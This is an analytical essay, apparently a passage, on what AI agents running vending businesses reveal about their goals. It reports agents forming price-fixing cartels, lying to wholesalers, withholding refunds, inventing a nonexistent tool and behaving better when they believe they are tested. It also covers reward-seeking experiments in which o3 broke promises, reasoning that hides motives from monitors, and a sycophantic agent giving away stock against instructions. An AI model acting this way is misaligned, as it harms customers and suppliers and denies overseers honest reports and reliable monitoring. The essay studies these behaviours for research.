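The agents' results didn't generally improve with experience either. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165 and found that daily growth in net assets fell in 13 of the 15 runs. If growth were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would fall in at least 13 about once in 270 times.

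The runs were not independent, though, because all of them used the same simulated world. The first period lasts from mid-January to mid-February and the second from mid-May to mid-June, so every agent faced the same change in weather and holidays. Stock had also built up, raising storage costs. An agent could have learned a lot about its customers and still grown more slowly. Shi and colleagues warn against concluding from the comparison that feedback did or didn't improve the agents' decisions.

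An experimenter could measure how much the notes helped by copying a run on day 135 and erasing the notebook in one copy. Both copies would face the same seasonal effects on sales, so if they then earned the same, the notes weren't helping.

### Lost plans and borrowed ones

Memory failures can make an agent look more short-sighted than it is. Suppose an agent decides in April to keep $1,000 for summer stock, loses the plan in a compaction and spends the money in May. Its bank balance looks the same as that of an agent that never planned beyond the week. Forgetting could also have caused the inconsistent policies in *RetailBench* and some of the Stockholm café's surplus orders.

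Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. *T1* (2026) describes a setup error during training that made 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had finished, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30. Anyone who saw only the number of turns might have blamed the agents' planning.

The software used to run a model can make a large difference, even when the model is strong. Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's version preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra chooses which strategy notes to carry forward, including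 unfinished plans. Testing Astra with only the standard software would have underestimated how well it can follow a plan.

Good notes can also make an agent seem to plan ahead more than it does. If a file contains the line "order 200 extra cans in the last week of May", almost any competent model that reads it in May will place the order, even if it doesn't care about the summer and had no plan of its own that morning. Somebody else may even have done the planning, as with the compulsory checks in Project Vend, which Anthropic compares to institutional memory.

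To separate the effect of the notes from that of the model, an experimenter could give one agent's notebook to a different model halfway through a run and give the original model an empty one. If the new model carries out the old plan, the notes are enough to explain the behaviour. If the original model soon writes much the same plan again, the model or its instructions must be producing it. AutoVend would suit this experiment because its notebook is so short, but the experimenter would also have to remove the conversation history, which carries over from day to day and could contain the plan.

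## Did the behaviour come from lasting goals, assigned goals or the immediate context?

One model can leave a plan in a notebook for another to follow, so a plan that outlasts a change of model doesn't show why the agent follows it. An agent might order cola because of an assigned goal, a lasting goal of its own or its immediate context. These explanations predict different behaviour when someone changes the agent's job, deadline or notes.

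### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | Assigned goal | Lasting goal of its own | Reaction to context | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment survives a change of goal | Only if it also serves the new goal | Yes | Only while text about the old goal is in view | No controlled test; the AI Village changed the goals but kept the agents' notes |
| Investment falls near the stated end | Yes, if nothing after the end counts | Not if the goal reaches past the end | Only if messages draw attention to the date | No; a few cases suggest it, but nobody moved the end date |
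| Investment continues when the prompting text is gone | Yes, if the agent can work out the plan again | Yes | No | No; compaction removes text, but nobody compared copies with and without it |
| Investment continues when it lowers the score | Only by mistake | Yes | Yes, by accident | Partly; agents made costly choices, but nobody set out to make saving costly |

In the AI Village, most projects lapsed when the organisers set a new goal, as we would expect if the agents were mainly following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to its list of computer faults for six months, even after the organisers asked it to stop. It may have had a lasting goal, but its stored memories could also have prompted it to return to the list each time.

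The last row of the table is the most useful for separating an agent's own goals from its assigned one. Kimi K3's repeated order in AutoVend slightly lowered its score, but the identical bundle of products suggests that it was copying its earlier order rather than pursuing a goal of holding stock. Claude Fable 5.2's small, cautious orders in Vending-Bench 2 also left it with less money. But 新智元 reports that it interpreted suppliers' bankruptcies as traps, and an agent that expects traps has good reason to risk less on each order, even if it only wants the highest balance.

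An agent that wanted its business to continue for its own sake might also resist anyone who tried to stop it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) found no sign of this at the company's seven office vending machines. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as their job required, but none refused maintenance or a shutdown. When an employee warned one agent, which ran on GPT-5, that it might be shut down permanently for lying, it thanked him for raising the matter and changed how it handled purchases. These were models from mid-2025, though, and such a goal is hard to detect in an agent whose job is already to make the business grow.

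### Why saving under these instructions reveals so little

The Vending-Bench 2 instructions tell the agent that it will be evaluated on making profits and managing the machine effectively, then specify a single measure, its bank balance after a year. Claude World quotes a blunter instruction from the test of Claude Opus 4.6, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

Any competent agent with these instructions will try to accumulate money, even if it has no lasting goal of doing so. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has that goal, and we expect it to build up cash in 95% of runs either way. Seeing it build up cash then leaves our estimate at 10%.

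A job in which saving is a mistake would be far more informative. Suppose the agent has to spend all of a $1,000 party budget by Friday. A model with the goal might hold some money back 60% of the time, and a model without it only 5% of the time, through carelessness. If the agent does hold money back, the chance that it has the goal rises to

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any behaviour that the instructions already reward, including buying in bulk and keeping a cartel together.

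The Arena also makes an agent's motives harder to identify. According to instructions quoted by Distill Intelligence, Andon Labs warned Claude Mythos Preview in its test that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". The warning gave the agent a consequence to consider beyond its final balance. An agent that wants to keep running would compete harder because of it, but so would one that takes it as a strong hint about what its operator wants.

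If Andon Labs removed the warning and the agents became gentler, that wouldn't show which of these mattered. Andon Labs could learn more by keeping the competition but changing the stakes, for example by telling the agents that the less profitable ones will move to another street. An agent that was fighting for survival should compete less hard, while one trying to please its operator should compete about as hard as before.

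The early version of Mythos Preview was "substantially more aggressive" in this test than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so even a threat of shutdown didn't make the models all run their businesses the same way. Andon Labs didn't get to test the finished model, which Anthropic expected to behave somewhat better.

### Did softer instructions change the behaviour?

The first Project Vend shop had milder instructions than Vending-Bench 2. In the part it published, Anthropic asked Claudius to make profits but didn't order it to maximise anything or mention a final evaluation. Claudius also behaved very differently from the agents in Vending-Bench 2. It gave money away to customers, while Opus 4.6, one of those agents, kept a refund it had promised.

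The wording may not explain the difference in behaviour, because nearly everything else differed too. Claudius ran on an older model, served real people who were trying to trick it, had no rival shops to collude with and couldn't pay suppliers itself. No published comparison seems to change only the wording of Vending-Bench.

In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic gave the shop stricter management and new targets, but also newer models and more tools, so comparing the two phases can't isolate the effect of the targets. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, called for discipline but approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency. Anthropic observes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, so the sterner role may have affected how Seymour talked more than what it approved.

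In the simulation, models given much the same task also behaved differently, as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did when they had the chance to form cartels. An order to do whatever it takes may make it clear to an agent that bluffing is allowed, but it doesn't determine what the agent does.

### Too eager to help

Anthropic blames many of Project Vend's failures on training that made the models too eager to help. Andon Labs saw the same problem at its other office machines, where agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it.

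The most extreme case was a "Happy Hour" run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, which offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for $50,000 of credit, the agent agreed and then let him pay the $1,000 price out of that credit. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, and it had taken $40 for them.

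The agent called the credit deal an "incredible business investment" that would give the shop capital. The deal was a ruinous loan, so the agent's talk of investment was a poor guide to whether it was planning ahead. The agent seems to have got the idea from the customer, who had just offered it "up-front capital to grow the business".

This is the best evidence of a lasting goal in any of these businesses, if a general tendency to please whoever is asking counts as a goal. The tendency appeared in different shops, continued despite instructions against it and cost the agents a lot of money. But it works against saving, and it is short-sighted, because a shop that gives everything away can't serve its customers next month.

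The immediate context also affected behaviour. Andon Labs reports that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible, effectively countered customers' requests. After someone questioned the finances, the Happy Hour agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. The profit goal had been in its instructions all along, but a recent message made the agent act on it. The goal apparently had some influence, but less than a stream of enthusiastic customers.

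Eagerness to please explains less of what happened in the simulation. An agent that refuses refunds and lies to wholesalers isn't being nice to the people who email it. It might still be trying to please the operator who wrote its instructions, and treating customers and suppliers only as means to a higher balance. If so, the same trained tendency could make an agent too accommodating in an office and ruthless in a benchmark, depending on whom it thinks it is serving. Anthropic doesn't make this argument, and nobody has tested it.

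### What Fable 5 would not do

Andon Labs's explanation for the misconduct in its simulations is that models have learned in training what they can get away with.

Andon Labs' main example is Claude Fable 5, which started cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud. The company speculates that it refused because fraud is easier to detect. Andon Labs also thought that several of the actions Fable 5 refused were less harmful than those it took, so the severity of the harm doesn't seem to explain which actions it refused.

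The refusal may also have depended on who suggested the crime. Fable 5 came up with the price agreements itself, but Andon Labs was pushing it towards the fraud. A model may be more likely to refuse a crime that somebody else proposes, particularly if its training included many attempts to talk it into wrongdoing.

The way Fable 5 colluded also only partly fits the detection theory. It wrote "it's technically collusion" in its reasoning and sent its proposals by email, and Andon Labs could read both. An agent carefully avoiding detection would have revealed less. But Fable 5 also thought about "plausible deniability". Training could have taught it to avoid whatever an automated check tends to catch without teaching it to hide its reasoning.

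Andon Labs could vary detectability and harm separately. It could announce in some runs that an automatic monitor reports every email about prices, and in others give Fable 5 the chance to submit a false insurance claim that nobody will check. If Fable 5 is responding to the risk of detection, it should give up its cartels in the monitored runs and become more willing to submit the false claim. If it still refuses the claim, it probably has a firmer objection to fraud.

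If the detection theory applies to investment, an agent would protect its reputation only where it expects to be watched. It might pay refunds for months in a closely monitored shop, then stop as soon as the monitoring failed. The refunds would look like patience, even though the agent didn't care whether its customers came back.

### A businessman in a game

Some readers of the Fable 5 results think the agent was competently following orders to maximise profit and had no hidden motive. In their view, it is playing a businessman called Charles Paxton, and its conduct shows how it thinks that role should be played.

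Fable 5 gave this reading some support when it argued that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs says the model's excuses often relied on its awareness that it was in a simulation. But Fable 5 also rejected price-fixing as wrong "even in a simulation" before pursuing it, so at least at that moment its reasoning treated the ordinary rules as still applying in a game. As Petersson argues, a model that can't reliably keep a game separate from real business is a worry either way.

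A model that thinks nobody real will suffer may behave worse, but simulation awareness can also make a model behave better if it thinks somebody is watching and grading it. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned somewhat like this when it turned down a price agreement as risky. Andon Labs reports that the model's awareness of the simulation sometimes led it to consider what punishment the designers might have programmed in.

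peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect of this kind. The test environment contained a tempting shortcut, and in half of the comparison the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly responded, going from 57% to 53%.

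That experiment took only a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. Still, one sentence in the prompt changed its behaviour a great deal, so we can't assume that an agent in Vending-Bench 2 would treat real customers the same way. It might treat them worse if it had behaved better because it was being tested.

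Anthropic has looked for the same influence in its models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and another model scored them, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts, the model's sense that it was being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Vending-Bench has the same gap, since a model might pay a refund out of kindness, to help the business or to do well on the test.

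Suspicion can also help an agent pursue its assigned goal. 新智元 notes that Fable 5.2 was partly right, because the benchmark's description lists dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands among its difficulties. An agent that expects the designers to bankrupt its supplier has a good reason to find a second one, even if it doesn't believe the supplier is real.

### Pursuing whatever someone is scoring

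An agent might also pursue whatever it believes is being scored, regardless of what its operator or customers want. Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. A model could learn either to do the tasks well or to work out what the grader rewards.

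Reward-seeking is hard to detect while the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for it by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies each of several partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed.

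They then gave both copies a programming job in which each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Each copy could keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

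The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and it also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. The documents had to show that the grader and the leadership wanted different things, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that its developers and users want the same. It would then change its behaviour to serve them.

In Vending-Bench 2, the final balance is both what the agent is assigned to maximise and how it is scored, so an agent that wants to do its job and one that wants a high score will both try to finish with as much money as possible. They would behave differently only if the second agent came to believe it was being graded on something else, such as its honesty with customers.

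The Happy Hour agent may have been pursuing a score in a much cruder way. A customer had asked it to include ratings for "Trust" and "Business" in every message, and it gave the man who bought the $50,000 of credit ten out of ten for both. Andon Labs says the agent seemed far more focused on these ratings than on profits. But this could be explained just as well by the agent copying the format of its earlier messages, so it is only weak evidence that an unofficial score can displace the assigned goal.

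Højmark and colleagues tested unfinished models on programming tasks, not finished models running shops, and they say that reward-seeking can vary with the situation. Their experiment therefore shows that training can produce this motive, but not that it influenced any of the agents running vending machines.

How far ahead a reward-seeking agent plans could depend on when it expects to be graded and why it wants approval. If it thinks it will be graded after a year, it will invest until shortly before then. If it thinks a grader reads every email, it may pay a refund today without considering whether the customer will return. It could also want approval as a means to something later, such as avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence. That would be a very long-term investment, but Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish it from wanting approval for its own sake.

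### How far can we trust the agents' reasoning?

Much of the evidence for motives comes from text that the agents wrote before they acted, and this text is often informative. When the agent in one of Andon Labs' office shops invented the names of four colleagues, it first acknowledged in its reasoning that it had no real names to give, which showed that it wasn't confused.

But an absence of suspicious reasoning proves little. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts included such an action without mentioning a grader. They conclude that written reasoning is not a robust or comprehensive measure of reward-seeking.

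Reasoning can also suggest a motive that the agent never acts on. The chief executive agent in one of Andon Labs' deployments wrote about "empire" and "nuclear" authority, but the company saw no matching attempt to gain power. TechRepublic describes a more worrying mismatch, in which Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, a US competition law, and then moved to a similar kind of coordination.

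Explanations that agents give afterwards are less reliable. The GPT-5 agent that faced a shutdown had claimed to use a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. When an employee doubted that the tool existed, the agent invented an internal name for it, a list of inputs and the data it returned. An agent can invent reasons for its own behaviour in the same way.

Andon Labs also gives its agents private notes and tells them nobody else can read the notes, but the company monitors them. This may catch an agent that is careful only in public. It will work less well with models that suspect they are being tested, and the company expects more capable reasoning models to be able to hide their motives.

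In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) study other kinds of misconduct by asking what the model believed and what alternatives it had. They treat its reasoning transcript cautiously, as one more piece of evidence. The reasons an agent gives while running a shop deserve the same caution, and can be tested by what they predict. If Fable 5 really skipped a refund because little time remained, it should pay similar refunds when it has another year.

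### Varying the deadline, the goal and the notes

An experimenter could test these explanations with a single offer. Suppose an agent in Vending-Bench 2 sells ten cans of cola a day, has none in storage and normally pays $1 a can. On day 330, a supplier offers it 600 cans at $0.80 each, or $480 in all.

If the business ends in 35 days, the agent can sell only 350 of them. Those would have cost $350 at the usual price, so the agent loses $130 by accepting the offer. If the business has 400 days left, the agent sells all 600 and saves $120. Accepting is then an investment, because the agent spends much more now than it needs to for the coming weeks.

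The experimenter would copy the agent just before the offer and change three things independently:

- **The end date.** The business closes in 35 days or in 400.
- **The goal.** The instructions say that only the balance on the last day counts, or only the balance a week from now.
- **The notes.** The agent keeps its notes and recent messages, or sees only the instructions, the offer and its current stock, sales and prices.

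The second change sets the agent's goal independently of how long the business will run. If only next week's balance counts, the agent needs just 70 cans, and buying 600 lowers its score by $410 even if the business continues beyond next week.

| Situation | Assigned goal | Lasting goal of building up the business | Reaction to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days left, last day counts | Accept | Accept | Depends on the recent text |
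| 35 days left, last day counts | Refuse | Refuse, unless it values stock for its own sake | Probably the same choice as with 400 days |
| 400 days left, next week counts | Refuse | Accept | Probably the same choice again |
| Any of these, with notes removed | Same choice as before | Same choice as before | Choice may change |

The third row is the most important because an agent that accepts the offer there gives up its own score for a business that will outlast the evaluation. The experimenter would have to check that the agent had understood the instructions, since a careless agent might accept any discount. The experimenter would also have to edit the old notes wherever they mention the end date, or the agent could find two deadlines and follow the wrong one.

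Three changes with two settings each make eight versions. Twenty copies of each would make 160 short runs, each lasting about a week. Andon Labs says a whole year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so the 160 runs would cost roughly $320, plus the cost of the original runs. If 16 of 20 copies accepted the offer with 400 days left and only four of 20 did with 35 days left, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The copies should come from several original runs, because a habit in one agent's history would otherwise affect them all.

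A reward-seeking agent would make the same choices as one that follows its assigned goal, so telling them apart takes another test. The experimenter could train two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about what graders of business simulations reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. For the leading closed models, only a company with access to the model's training could do this. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would be easier, but Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

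The same design could test the agent's conduct as well as how it manages stock. Half the copies could receive the order to do whatever it takes, and the other half a request to run the business honestly, with the end date and notes varied as before. Refunds would be a fair measure only if the simulated customers remembered how the agent had treated them and the agent could learn from its sales that they did.

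Finally, some runs should continue past their stated end without warning, with no new target and no promise of another evaluation. The stock, suppliers and customer relations the agent had at the stated end would show whether it had prepared for anything beyond its deadline. An announced extension couldn't show this, because the agent would prepare for the extra time as part of its job.

The agent's next actions would be harder to interpret. If it ordered more cola, it might care about the business, or it might be following old instructions still in its context window. The experimenter could remove those instructions from half the copies and also offer them an unrelated task. A copy that kept returning to the vending machine without those instructions would show something much closer to a goal of its own.

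A surprise extension would work only if the model didn't expect it. Fable 5.2 recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper, and a later model could likewise recall reports of extensions. It might then keep spare stock on the last day because it expected the test to continue.
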